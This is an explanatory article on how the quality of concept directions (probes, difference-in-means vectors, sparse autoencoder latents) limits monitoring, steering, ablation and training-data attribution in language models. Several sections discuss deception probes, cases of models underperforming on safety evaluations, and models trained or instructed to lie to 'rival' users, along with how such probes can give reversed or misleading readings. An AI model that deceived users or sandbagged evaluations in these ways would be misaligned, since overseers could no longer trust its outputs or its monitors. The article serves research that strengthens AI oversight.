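# How the quality of probes limits the safety interventions built on them

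## Concept directions and the interventions built on them

A large language model turns text into long lists of numbers, and researchers can often tell from those numbers alone whether a concept such as deception, refusal or flattery is present. They usually do this by comparing the numbers with a direction, which is another list of numbers meant to represent the concept. AI developers and safety researchers use directions to flag suspicious conversations, to change a model's behaviour while it runs, and to find the training data that caused an unwanted behaviour. All of these uses assume that the direction represents the intended concept. If a direction for "deception" in fact tracks formal wording, a monitor that relies on it will flag people who write formally, and a data filter that relies on it will remove formal text instead of deceptive text.

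*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes sycophantic agreement, where a model repeats a user's wrong claim, from genuine agreement, where the claim is right. For example, a model shows sycophantic agreement if it answers 6 when asked for 18 − 12 under a neutral prompt, but answers 5 when the user says the answer is 5. The paper counts only questions that the model answers correctly under a neutral prompt, because a wrong answer could otherwise reflect poor arithmetic.

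### Activations

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer and token position, it computes a list of numbers called the activation, written h here. In commonly studied models, this list contains several thousand numbers. Each layer mixes in information from earlier tokens, so the activation at the end of a reply can carry information about the whole exchange, including whether the reply endorsed a mistake.

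A concept direction is a vector in activation space that researchers take to represent a human concept, however they found it. A list of several thousand activations is a point in a space with that many dimensions, so researchers can test whether replies that endorse a mistake lie towards one side of the space, and which direction leads there.

### Three ways to find a direction

A linear probe is a simple classifier that learns to predict a label from activations. To build one for sycophantic agreement, a researcher collects replies, labels each 1 if it endorses the user's error and 0 if it does not, records the activations, and fits a logistic regression:

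P(reply endorses the error) = σ(w · h + b)

The dot product w · h multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, b is an offset, and σ converts the total to a value between 0 and 1. Fitting selects the w and b whose outputs best match the labels, and the weight vector w is the concept direction. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) fits probes this way for individual layers and attention heads (components within a layer), then reuses w to change the model's answers.

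A difference-in-means direction needs no fitting. It is the average activation on examples with the concept, μ₁, minus the average on examples without it, μ₀:

v = μ₁ − μ₀

*Defense-in-Depth for LLMs* (2026) builds its vector from 100 questions in which a user states a wrong belief. Each question has one reply that endorses the belief and one that corrects it, and the vector is the average difference between the activations for the two replies at layer 20.

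The two recipes sometimes agree closely. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compares them by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. For compassion, the similarity was 0.99 in a Llama model and 0.98 in a Qwen model. For honesty, it was 0.94 in Llama but only 0.80 in Qwen, where honest and dishonest examples overlapped more. When the groups overlap, logistic regression rotates its boundary to classify as many examples as possible, which turns w away from the line between the two averages.

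Both recipes start from labelled examples. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) starts without any. It is a second network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few out of many learned directions:

h ≈ d₀ + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Here d₀ is a fixed offset, and m is usually much larger than the number of entries in h. Each learned unit is called a latent, dᵢ is its direction, and zᵢ, which is never negative, measures how active it is on a given token. Training minimises the squared error of the reconstruction plus a penalty on the sum of the zᵢ, which keeps most latents at zero most of the time (*From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, 2026). A researcher who wants a direction for sycophantic agreement looks for a latent that is active on text where a model gives in to a mistaken user, and takes its dᵢ as v. The researcher therefore labels the direction after training has fixed it,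 and the label may be wrong.

### Four uses of one vector

Suppose activations had only two entries, the first tracking agreement with errors and the second tracking reply length. Suppose the sycophantic replies in a dataset also happened to be long, with an average activation of (3, 4), against (1, 2) for replies that correct the user. The difference in means is (2, 2), which is as much a direction for length as for sycophancy. Length is a dataset artefact here, a property that correlates with the label in the training examples but is not the concept. Examples matched for length would have given a difference of (2, 0).

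| Operation | Clean v = (2, 0) | Contaminated v = (2, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Score a short sycophantic reply, h = (3, 1) | 6 | 8 |
| Score a long honest reply, h = (1, 5) | 2 | 12 |
| Steer h = (3, 1) with c = −0.5 | (2, 1) | (2, 0) |
| Ablate v from h = (3, 1) | (0, 1) | (1, −1) |
| Training example to remove first | the short sycophantic reply | the long honest reply |

**Scoring.** A monitor computes a text's score, v · h, and flags the text when the score passes a threshold. An error in v makes the monitor flag texts that have a different property and miss texts that have the intended one.

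**Steering.** Steering replaces h with h + cv while the model runs. A positive c should strengthen the behaviour and a negative c should weaken it. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with a sycophancy vector and a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. Told that people should eat only dessert at every meal, the model called this a great idea with c = 2 and declined to recommend the diet with c = −2. On multiple-choice questions testing sycophancy, however, steering the 13-billion-parameter model in either direction lowered the average probability of the sycophantic answer, from 0.63 without steering to 0.56 with the vector subtracted and 0.60 with it added. If v is wrong, steering changes something in addition to the intended behaviour, or instead of it.

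**Ablation** removes a direction v by subtracting the part of the activation h that lies along it, which gives h − (v · h / ‖v‖²)v, where ‖v‖ is the length of v. With an SAE, one can instead set a single latent's zᵢ to zero. A mistake in v leaves some of the concept in place and deletes information that the model may need for other things (see the last column of the table).

**Ranking training data.** Training data attribution means estimating which training examples caused a behaviour. The established approach, influence functions, estimates how the behaviour would shift if one example counted slightly more or less in training, which takes a lot of computing. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) shows that a much faster score, the dot product of v with each training example's activation, roughly approximates an influence calculation aimed at the concept. Scoring 1,000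 examples took 57 seconds, compared with 1,161 seconds for influence functions. A developer can then inspect the top-ranked examples as possible causes, or delete them and retrain. If v is wrong, the developer deletes the wrong examples and the retrained model still shows the behaviour.

The plain dot product has another weakness that even a perfect v would not fix. An example can score high even if the model would already have written much the same reply, so training on it changes little. Kowal and colleagues describe a remedy from earlier work, which generates the model's own reply to the same prompt and scores only the difference between the activations for the two replies. This method took 142 seconds on the same examples.

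### Measuring how well a direction ranks texts

The quality of a score is usually measured by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores above a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose two sycophantic replies score 5 and 2, and two honest replies score 3 and 1. The sycophantic reply scores higher in three of the four possible sycophantic-honest pairs (5 against 3, 5 against 1, and 2 against 1), so the AUROC is 0.75. A value of 1 is a perfect ranking, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and a value below 0.5 means that positive examples tend to score below negative ones.

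An AUROC measures performance only on the examples used to compute it. In the two-entry model above, the contaminated direction would get a near-perfect AUROC on a test set with the same accidental difference in length, and no one could detect that difference from the AUROC alone.

### Readable, correctly labelled, used

People often run three claims about a concept direction together. They need different evidence.

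The most modest of these claims is that *the information can be read from the activations*, and a high AUROC on fresh examples directly supports it.

Whether a direction represents the concept it is labelled with can depend on the layer it is taken from. Vennemeyer and colleagues computed difference-in-means directions for sycophantic and for genuine agreement at every layer of several models, using the same labels throughout. In the early layers of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, the two directions were almost the same, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99. A "sycophancy" direction taken from those layers would represent agreement of any kind, and steering against it could stop the model from agreeing with users who are right. By layer 25 the similarity had fallen to about 0.07, and in the middle layers the directions distinguished the two behaviours with an AUROC above 0.97.

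The format of the examples can cause the same kind of error. Panickssery and colleagues built their vectors from multiple-choice questions that end in the letter A or B, and found that the activations separated by letter for every behaviour. If the sycophantic option had always been A, the vector would have included the difference between the two letters. Catching this kind of error requires test examples in which the concept and the artefact don't occur together.

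The claim that *the model uses the direction* is causal. A model can compute something at one layer and never use it again. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, gives such leftover information as a reason that a probe's accuracy does not show what a model's decisions depend on. Philosophers make the same distinction. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses Harding's proposal that a system represents something only if it uses the information for its task. Evidence that a model uses a direction therefore has to come from intervening on it. When Vennemeyer and colleagues steered the Qwen model along the sycophantic-agreement direction, the rate of sycophantic agreement changed by 16.6 percentage points, averaged over layers, while the largest change in the other behaviours averaged 1.0 point.

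An intervention also needs a baseline, because almost any large change to the activations will change what a model writes. A null direction is a baseline direction built without the concept, such as a random vector or a difference in means computed after shuffling the labels. If the null direction has the same effect at the same strength, the effect is only weak evidence about the concept.

Successful steering does not show that a vector's label is correct either. The contaminated vector in the table lowers agreement with errors by exactly as much as the clean one, and its harm appears only in the table's other entry. Vennemeyer and colleagues give a similar explanation for why earlier researchers could steer "sycophancy" as one behavior. A vector built from mixed examples overlaps with the separate directions for agreement and flattery, so steering with it changes both.

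### A short history

Concept directions predate today's chatbots. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) trained a linear classifier on an image network's activations to tell pictures of a concept, such as stripes, from random pictures. They called the vector perpendicular to the classifier's boundary a concept activation vector, and measured how much a small step along it raised the network's score for "zebra". Their results already raised the concern that a vector may track something other than the concept it is named for. When they sorted pictures of stripes by a vector for "CEO", pinstripes came out on top, probably because the vector reflected suits more than running a company. A random set of pictures also yields a vector, so they retrained each concept's vector, typically 500 times with different random pictures, and kept only concepts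 with consistent results. This test is a forerunner of the null direction.

Language researchers raised further doubts about probes. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to predict parts of speech and also tags assigned to words at random, which a probe can only memorise. A small neural network reached 97.3% accuracy on parts of speech and 92.8% on the random tags, while a linear probe scored 97.2% and 71.2%. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, reviewed the field and named the disconnect between probe and model as a main limitation. The experiments he surveyed gave mixed results. One group used a probe to adjust a model's activations and improved its handling of subject-verb agreement. Another found that removing properties that probes could read very well did not necessarily reduce the model's performance much.

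In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) combined reading and controlling concepts in large language models, with honesty as their main example. They used the same vector to score activations by dot product, steer the model by addition and remove the concept's component by projection. They treated prediction accuracy as evidence only of correlation, and called for experiments that stimulate, remove and restore the activity before drawing causal conclusions. They also warned that what works for reading a concept may not work for controlling it.

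### What limits the intervention?

Detection has since become very good in some tests. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) reached AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999 on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, in settings such as concealed insider trading. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary chats, their probe caught 95 to 99% of the deceptive replies. They still judged this insufficient as a robust defence. The false alarms would also be a burden at scale, with 10,000 in every million ordinary chats.

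A poor probe is only one possible reason that steering against sycophancy might disappoint. If the vector is contaminated, cleaner examples should improve steering, ablation and data filtering together. But the vector may also be an excellent detector of something that the model does not act on, in which case a higher AUROC would not improve steering. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) found that for truthfulness and sentiment, in all three models tested, the best direction for detecting the concept was not the best one for steering, which gives some reason to take this possibility seriously. The intervention may also have limits of its own. Panickssery and colleagues found that large multipliers degrade the text, and no improvement in v guarantees that a model will unlearn a habit it had before it saw the suspect data. Researchers can tell these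 cases apart by improving the direction, holding the rest of the intervention fixed, and checking whether the effect grows.

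## Theory: why a direction that detects a concept may fail to control it

A direction can detect a concept well but control it badly because the concept correlates with something else in the training data. This can happen even without such a correlation, because the weights that best read a signal from the activations usually differ from the change the signal makes to the activations. Small examples with two-dimensional activations show both problems.

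### An artefact that always accompanies the concept

Suppose the concept adds 1 to the first entry of the activation, and a dataset artefact, say formal wording, adds 2 to the second. In the probe's training data, every text with the concept also has the artefact, and no other text has either. Both entries carry independent random noise with variance 1. The average activation is then (1, 2) with the concept and (0, 0) without it, and the difference-in-means direction, scaled to length 1, is

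v = (1, 2)/√5 ≈ (0.45, 0.89)

Texts with the concept have an average score v · h of √5 ≈ 2.24, and the other texts average 0. Since v has length 1, the noise in each score also has variance 1. The difference between a random positive score and a random negative score therefore follows a normal distribution with mean 2.24 and variance 2. The AUROC is the chance that this difference is above zero:

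AUROC = Φ(2.24/√2) = Φ(1.58) ≈ 0.94

Here Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below x.

Now keep v and change only the test data, so that half of all texts have the artefact whether or not they have the concept. The concept contributes 1/√5 ≈ 0.45 to a score and the artefact contributes 4/√5 ≈ 1.79. In a quarter of positive-negative pairs only the positive text has the artefact, and the average gap is still 2.24. In half of the pairs the artefact cancels out and the gap is 0.45. In the remaining quarter only the negative text has it, and the gap is 0.45 − 1.79 = −1.34. Dividing each gap by √2 as before gives

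AUROC = ¼ Φ(1.58) + ½ Φ(0.32) + ¼ Φ(−0.95) ≈ 0.59

If the artefact occurs only in texts without the concept, every pair has the gap of −1.34, and the AUROC is Φ(−0.95) ≈ 0.17.

| Artefact in the test data | AUROC of v = (1, 2)/√5 | AUROC of the concept axis (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Always with the concept, as in training | 0.94 | 0.76 |
| Independent of the concept | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| Only without the concept | 0.17 | 0.76 |

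The correct direction has a lower AUROC than the contaminated one on data that resemble the training set, so a researcher who used that score to choose between them would pick the contaminated direction.

The error in v affects each intervention differently. Steering adds cv, which moves the artefact twice as far as the concept for any c. A data filter gives a document with only the artefact an average score of 1.79, four times the 0.45 of a document with only the concept. With a threshold halfway between the two training averages, it would remove about 75% of the artefact-only documents and 25% of the concept-only ones. Ablation keeps 80% of the concept in a concept-only text, turning (1, 0) into (0.8, −0.4). The training average doesn't reveal this failure, because ablation turns the average positive activation (1, 2) into exactly (0, 0).

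A better method of fitting the probe would not help, because when the noise is equal in every direction, the best possible linear classifier for these training data also points along (1, 2). The only solution is to add training texts in which the artefact and the concept occur separately.

### Filters and patterns

Researchers who decode brain recordings found that this problem arises even with clean data. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) distinguishes a filter, the weights that best extract a signal from the recorded channels, from a pattern, which is how the signal appears in those channels. Suppose one electrode records a brain signal plus the heartbeat, x₁ = s + d, and another records only the heartbeat, x₂ = d. Subtracting the second from the first recovers the signal exactly, so the filter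 is (1, −1). The signal is present only at the first electrode, so the pattern is (1, 0). The filter's large weight on the second electrode is therefore not evidence of brain activity there, and a surgeon who relied on such weights might operate in the wrong place.

A filter w can be converted into its pattern a with the covariance matrix Σ of the channels:

a = Σw / Var(w · x)

Each entry of the pattern is the covariance of one channel with the extracted signal, divided by the signal's variance. In the heartbeat example, the extracted signal s has covariance Var(s) with x₁ and zero with x₂, which gives the correct pattern, (1, 0). The filter and pattern point the same way if the channels are uncorrelated and have equal variance, but Haufe and colleagues note that channels in real recordings are hardly ever uncorrelated.

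They also construct a case in which two classes of recordings have the averages (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0). The second channel alone carries no information about the class, but its noise correlates with the noise in the first channel, so a classifier can use it to cancel some of that noise. The best weights are proportional to (1, 2), with twice as much weight on the uninformative channel, and they raise the correlation between score and class from 0.83 to 0.92. Because the averages differ by (3, 0), replacing the fitted weights with the difference in means gives the right direction. That replacement would not help in the artefact example, which had the same weights because the averages themselves differed by (1, 2).

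The same algebra applies to language models. If both classes have the within-class covariance Σ_W and their averages differ by Δμ, the best linear classifier has the weights w = Σ_W⁻¹Δμ. Sadeghi and Becker show that its pattern is a multiple of Δμ. The full covariance is Σ = Σ_W + π(1 − π)ΔμΔμᵀ, where π is the share of positive examples, so

Σw = (1 + π(1 − π) Δμᵀ Σ_W⁻¹ Δμ) Δμ

Steering adds a vector to the activations, and the difference in means describes what the concept normally adds. This is a reason to steer with the difference in means even when a fitted probe detects the concept better.

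Using the pattern does not guarantee control, because the result also depends on what later layers do. Suppose a later layer computes x₁ − x₂. Adding the filter (1, −1) raises its output by 2, and adding the pattern (1, 0) raises it by 1. The filter is √2 times as long as the pattern, but it still has the larger effect per unit of length. However, it also lowers x₂, so any other component that uses x₂ would respond as if the heartbeat had changed. If the later layer uses only x₁, the pattern has the larger effect per unit of length.

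In image models, where experimenters can insert a concept themselves, patterns and filters behave as the theory predicts. In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) stamped a date onto some skin-lesion photographs, brightened some hand X-rays and generated synthetic birds with known parts. They recorded how adding each concept changed the activations, and took that change as the true direction. In all 13 convolutional layers of one network and on all three datasets, patterns aligned better with the true direction, while filters better separated images with the concept from images without it. The alignment result follows partly from the method, because a difference in means estimates the average change that a concept makes, and the study defined the true direction by that change. Pahde and colleagues also show that a filter's direction depends on units. Multiplying the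 concept's entry by 1,000 shrinks the classifier's weight on it in proportion, which turns the weight vector away from the concept.

Regression probes, which predict a quantity instead of a yes-or-no label, have a further weakness. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, derive the weight that such a probe puts on each principal direction of the activations (a set of axes along which the activations are uncorrelated):

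weight = cov(z, f) / (σ² + λ/n)

Here z is the activation's coordinate along that direction, σ² is its variance, f is the target, n is the number of examples and λ is the strength of the ridge penalty on large weights. A direction unrelated to the target still has a small covariance with it by chance, typically σσ_f/√n, where σ_f is the target's standard deviation. Without a penalty, the direction's weight is therefore about σ_f/(σ√n), which grows without limit as σ shrinks.

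An unpenalised regression probe trained on 10,000 examples, with a target of variance 1, typically gives an irrelevant direction a weight of about 0.01 if the direction's standard deviation is 1, and about 10 if it is 0.001. Each weight changes the predictions by only about 0.01, so accuracy hardly drops, but the weight vector points almost entirely along the direction that barely varies, and steering along it may do nothing. A penalty of λ = 100 cuts the weight of 10 to about 0.001 and leaves the other almost unchanged. When Emneby and colleagues edited Llama-2-7B along an unpenalised probe for people's birth years, the model's answers were as far from the intended decade as with no edit, while a penalised probe roughly halved the error. Their derivation covers only regression probes, whereas most probes for safety concepts are classifiers, and it does not show that a penalised probe finds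 a direction that the model uses.

### What activations and outputs leave open

The two-entry examples specify what later layers do, but in practice researchers often choose a direction from records of activations and outputs on a set of prompts. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) examine what such records can establish about an intervention. In one example, Gemma-2-9B answers the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" with probability 0.349. They ranked SAE latents by an importance score computed from activations and outputs. Ablating the top-ranked latent changed the probability to 0.353. Ablating the 23rd-ranked latent raised it to 0.403, although this edit was only a quarter of the size. They picked the example afterwards as an illustration, so it is not statistical evidence.

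Write H for the activations on a prompt, F(H) for the output of interest, such as the log-probability of the answer, and Δ(H) for the change that an intervention makes to the activations. The gradient ∇F(H) lists how fast the output changes as each activation entry changes. The quantity Guo and colleagues want to know is the average of the edit times the gradient:

α = E[Δ(H) · ∇F(H)]

They call α the intervention attribution. It is a first-order effect, so it is accurate for small edits but may be inaccurate for large ones.

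Their Proposition 1 concerns edits that are not a linear combination of differences between observed activations. Suppose two prompts have activations (0, 0) and (1, 0) and outputs 0 and 1. The functions F = x₁, F = x₁ + 5x₂ and F = x₁ − 5x₂ all fit both observations, because x₂ is zero on both prompts. Steering by 0.1 along the second axis would change their outputs by 0, +0.5 and −0.5 respectively, and the two observations are not enough to determine which change is correct.

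The general proof works the same way. Let ζ be any vector at right angles to every difference between observed activations, and let x₀ be one observed activation. The function F(x) + ζ · (x − x₀) matches F(x) on every observed activation, but the effect of the intervention changes by ζ · ū, where ū is the average edit. If ū lies partly outside the observed span, ζ can be chosen to produce any effect, positive or negative. Any statistic computed from the observed activations and outputs, such as a correlation, a difference in means, probe weights or an AUROC, is the same whichever ζ is chosen.

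Guo and colleagues found that almost every steering edit in their experiments lay outside the span of the observed differences. They compared prompts only within groups that shared a task, an answer and a length, and no group used for evaluation had more than eleven prompts. The observed differences in a group therefore spanned at most ten dimensions out of hundreds or thousands, and in the median case more than 99.9% of the steering edit's length lay outside those dimensions. The small groups explain much of this, because more prompts would cover more directions. The proposition also treats the rest of the network as an unknown function, but anyone with the model's weights can compute the gradient and remove the ambiguity for small edits.

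### Three sources of error in a probe's prediction

A probe can also mispredict an intervention that stays inside the observed span. To measure the error, Guo and colleagues turn a linear probe into a forecast. They regress the output on a latent's score, and multiply the fitted slope by the average change that the intervention makes to that score. Call the forecast ρ. Their Theorem 1 splits its error exactly into three terms:

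ρ − α = (Stein residual) + (omitted-variable term) − (edit-gradient covariance)

They give a miniature case for each term, in which the other two are zero.

| Activations | Output | Edit | Probe's forecast ρ | First-order effect α | Source of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 or 1, equally often | x³ | add 1 | 1 | 3 | Stein residual |
| (X, X) | x₂ | add 1 to x₁ | 1 | 0 | Omitted variable |
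| 0 or 2, equally often | x²/4 | set to 0 | −½ | −1 | Edit-gradient covariance |

The **Stein residual** can arise when the output is a curved function of the activation. For example, if the output is x³ and the activation x is always −1 or 1, the probe fits a slope of 1, because the output rises by 2 over a distance of 2. The curve's slope at both points is 3. The residual is zero if the output is linear in the activations or the activations are normally distributed.

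The **omitted-variable term** matters most for the use of concept directions. In the example H = (X, X), the two entries are always equal, and the output F = x₂ depends only on the second. A probe fitted to the first entry has slope Cov(X, X)/Var(X) = 1 and predicts the output perfectly. This slope implies that adding 1 to the first entry will raise the output by 1. But the gradient is (0, 1) and the edit is (1, 0), so the true effect is 1 × 0 + 0 × 1 = 0. The two entries always rose together in the probe's training prompts, so its pattern is (1, 1), but the edit changes only the first entry. By the theorem, the error is the dot product of the gradient with the difference between the pattern and the edit, (0, 1) · ((1, 1) − (1, 0)) = 1.

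A probe can also predict a behaviour without identifying its cause when an artefact always accompanies the concept. If the model's behaviour depends only on the artefact, a probe for the concept will predict the behaviour perfectly in training, but editing the concept alone will not change the behaviour. SAEs can lead to the same error because feature splitting and absorption can spread one concept over several latents whose scores are statistically dependent.

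The **edit-gradient covariance** arises when the size of the edit varies across prompts along with the model's sensitivity. Steering adds the same vector every time, so the term is zero. Ablation removes whatever is there, so the edit may be large on some prompts and zero on others. In the example, setting the activation to zero changes it by 0 on half of the prompts, where the gradient is 0, and by −2 on the other half, where the gradient is 1. The product of edit and gradient averages −1, but multiplying the average edit, −1, by the probe's slope of ½ gives a forecast of −½.

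This last case also shows the limits of gradients. Setting the activation to zero lowers the output from 1 to 0 on half of the prompts and leaves it at 0 on the rest, so the average change is −½. For this full ablation, the probe happens to give the right value, while the gradient's first-order estimate is twice the actual change.

### Tests on four models

Guo and colleagues checked the theory on GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, each with an SAE at one layer. Their eleven tasks included naming capitals, finding antonyms and adding numbers. They selected latents on 7,063 prompts and measured effects on 1,755 others, mostly with a probe that reads only the last token of the prompt.

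For steering along the selected latents, the median size of the first-order effect was 2.8 to 4.6% of the probe's coefficient, depending on the model, so the probe's forecast was typically more than 20 times too large. The Stein residual and the omitted-variable term both contributed heavily to this gap, with median sizes of 58 to 92% and 41 to 59% of the coefficient, respectively. Noisy coefficients could produce small ratios even if the probe were right on average, so the researchers simulated that case 20,000 times for each model. Every simulated median was larger than the observed one. The evidence is weaker for single latents, because the gap was statistically significant for only 227 of 756 latent-task pairs.

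For 380 latents chosen for their large probe coefficients, the gradient's first-order estimate of the effect of a small steering step had the right sign every time and nearly the right size, while the coefficients were too large by a median factor of 130 to 400. This is a weak test, because the steps changed the probability of the answer by a median of less than 0.1%, and a derivative should be accurate at that scale. Steps as large as a latent's highest observed activation are more informative. At that size, the first-order estimate still had the right sign for 93 to 98% of latents and was almost always closer to the measured response than the coefficient was. At five times that size, the estimate was off by more than half its own magnitude for 65 to 74% of the latents selected by importance score, but it was still closer than the coefficient in at least 95% of cases.

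The comparison is most striking for ablation. Among ablations that changed the output, gradients predicted the correct sign in 91 to 97% of cases and the probe in only 17 to 35%. The probe did worse than random guessing, but the scoring counts a prediction of zero as wrong. The probe predicts zero whenever a latent is inactive on the last token, even if the latent is active earlier in the prompt, where ablation also removes it. Many of the probe's errors are therefore predictions of no change rather than of a change in the wrong direction.

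A fairer test compares the probe's forecast with the first-order effect for each pair of latent and task. Among pairs where neither was negligible, the signs agreed for 217 and disagreed for 114, so the probe got the sign right about two times in three. Where the signs agreed, the probe overstated the effect by a median factor of 7.5 to 11, depending on the model. Guo and colleagues also tried probes that average over all positions in the prompt. These rarely forecast zero, but they still overstated the effects and got the sign wrong in 16 to 54% of cases.

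All these results come from one layer per model and short prompts with a known answer. Llama-3.1-8B contributed only 23 of the 756 pairs. Concepts such as deception or sycophancy may behave differently because they show up over whole replies rather than in the probability of one word.

### Choosing directions by their gradients

The remedy implied by this theory is to choose directions by their predicted effect rather than by how well they detect a concept. A researcher picks a number that the intervention should change, such as the log-probability of an answer. They run the model on a prompt, then make one backward pass, as in training, to get the gradient of that number at every position. Multiplying the gradient by a candidate edit and averaging over prompts estimates the edit's effect, called its attribution. The same backward pass works for every candidate, so the researcher doesn't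 need to run a separate intervention for each one.

Guo and colleagues compared ways of choosing which latent to steer in 28 combinations of a model and a task. With small steering steps, attribution ranked the most responsive latent first in all 28. The probe coefficient did so in 2 and the importance score in 4, close to the average of 3.3 expected from random choice. Attribution succeeded in 16 when the steps were as large as the highest observed activation, and in 5 when they were five times that size.

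They then used each method to choose sets of up to ten latents, and ablated these sets on prompts not used in the selection by attribution. The sets chosen by attribution had larger effects than those chosen by correlation or by probe coefficient in all 28 combinations. They also had larger effects than those chosen by difference in means in 24 combinations and by the importance score in 23, though the advantage over the importance score could be due to the choice of tasks. A large effect may also be undesirable, because attribution selects latents that change the answer's probability in either direction. A developer who wants to reduce sycophancy without harming other behaviours would have to compute attributions for those behaviours too.

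Gradients also cannot show what a direction means. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue this using the matrix J, which contains the gradients of all the model's output scores. To first order, steering with strength c along v changes the outputs by cJv. If Ju = 0 for some vector u, then v and v + u have the same effect to first order, and no test of the outputs can distinguish them at that level of approximation. J differs from prompt to prompt, so a vector that has no effect on one prompt may change the outputs on another.

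Their experiments are weaker than their argument. Adding random vectors at right angles to a steering vector made little difference to traits such as formality and politeness in two models. In one comparison, two vectors pointing in largely opposite directions (cosine similarity −0.54) also gave similar results for sentiment. That would be surprising if both steered effectively, so it may be that neither had much effect at the strength used.

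A contaminated vector could pass every steering test and still remove the wrong training data. Suppose the first coordinate represents the concept and the second an artefact that later layers ignore. Steering with (1, 2) and with (1, 0) then produces identical outputs. As a data filter, however, (1, 2) ranks an artefact-only document above a concept-only one, while (1, 0) ranks them in the opposite order.

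## Controlled tests of what probes have learned

Researchers test whether a probe tracks a concept or something correlated with it by designing data that separate the two. For example, they keep the phrasing of a harmful request but replace its content, or set up a task in which the true answer differs from the one the model is supposed to give. The probe's scores then show which of the two it tracks.

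Such tests matter most for deception probes, which do very well on ordinary data. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained theirs on simple material, either contrasting instructions to be honest or deceptive, or short role-playing scenarios. The probes reached AUROCs of 0.96 and above in quite different settings, such as concealed insider trading and deliberate underperformance on safety evaluations. A probe that had learned only the wording of its training set would be unlikely to transfer this well, so these results are strong evidence in favour of probes.

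The weak point is false alarms. The 1% false-alarm rate in that study comes from chats unrelated to deception, so it is weak evidence of how often the probe would flag honest replies in situations where a lie would be tempting. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports that the probe sometimes fired on completely honest replies, and that later work found that such probes often flag fiction and role-play. A probe would behave this way if it partly detected any departure from plain factual statements.

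### Two labels that coincide

In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) built a game in which a probe's training data are completely ambiguous. Each prompt states a secret bit, for instance that an access flag is set to 1. The user then claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the bit. A model that plays well tells allies the truth and tells rivals the opposite.

| Who asks | True answer | Prescribed answer |
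|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

Suppose a researcher fits a probe for the true answer using only the ally trials, because the model is honest there. The true and prescribed answers are the same on all of these trials, so a probe for the prescribed answer would get the same labels and end up with the same weights. Neither the training data nor a test on more ally trials can show which of the two answers the probe measures. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing.

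On rival trials, the true answer and the prescribed answer are always opposite, so their AUROCs add up to one. Suppose two rival trials with a true bit of 1 score 3 and 1, and two with a true bit of 0 score 4 and 2. A trial with a true bit of 1 outscores one with a true bit of 0 in only one of the four possible pairs (3 against 2), so the AUROC for the true answer is 0.25. For the prescribed answer, the positive and negative trials swap places, so the other three pairs are correctly ordered and the AUROC is 0.75. An AUROC of 0.1 for the true answer is therefore the same finding as an AUROC of 0.9 for the prescribed answer.

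Jayabahu used reinforcement learning to train Gemma-2-9B on the game, with a reward of 1 for telling an ally the truth, 1.5 for lying to a rival, and penalties for lying to an ally or telling a rival the truth. Each prompt assigned random letters to the two bit values, and the model had to answer with a letter, so a probe could not succeed by tracking one output symbol. After training, the model lied on every rival trial in the evaluation. At the final layer, the probe fitted on ally trials averaged an AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit on rival trials across three training runs. A probe fitted on both kinds of trial, with the true bit as its label, scored 1.000 on the same activations.

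A score of 0.006 means the probe's ranking is almost perfect but in reverse, as a probe for the prescribed answer would produce. A probe with no information would score about 0.5. Without the second probe, readers might naturally have concluded that the model had learned to hide the truth or had stopped representing it.

Other models, some of them trained and some merely instructed to lie to rivals, gave the following results at the final layer.

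| Model | Share of rival trials answered falsely | AUROC for truth, fitted on allies only | AUROC for truth, fitted on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, trained (three runs) | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained with larger steps and batches | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, instructed | 94% | 0.019 | 1.000 |
| Gemma-2-9B, instructed | 80% | 0.015 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained, one fixed answer to rivals | 47% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
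| Mistral-7B, trained, one fixed answer to rivals | 54% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

The last two models had learned to give rivals the same bit value whatever the truth was, which makes about half of those answers false. Their ally-fitted probes did not reverse. Ambiguous labels can therefore lead to a reversal but don't always, and Jayabahu found no simple rule, such as the rate of lying, that predicted it across models. In the models that showed a reversal, the ally-fitted probe ranked rival trials perfectly at some earlier layers and reversed only at later ones, so a developer who read one of those earlier layers would have seen nothing wrong.

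In four of the trained models, the probe fitted on both kinds of trial had a cosine similarity of 0.53 to 0.59 with the first probe, so it is not simply the first probe with its sign flipped, which would give −1. However, Jayabahu did not keep the AUROCs on held-out ally trials, so the results do not show that the second probe works equally well for allies and rivals.

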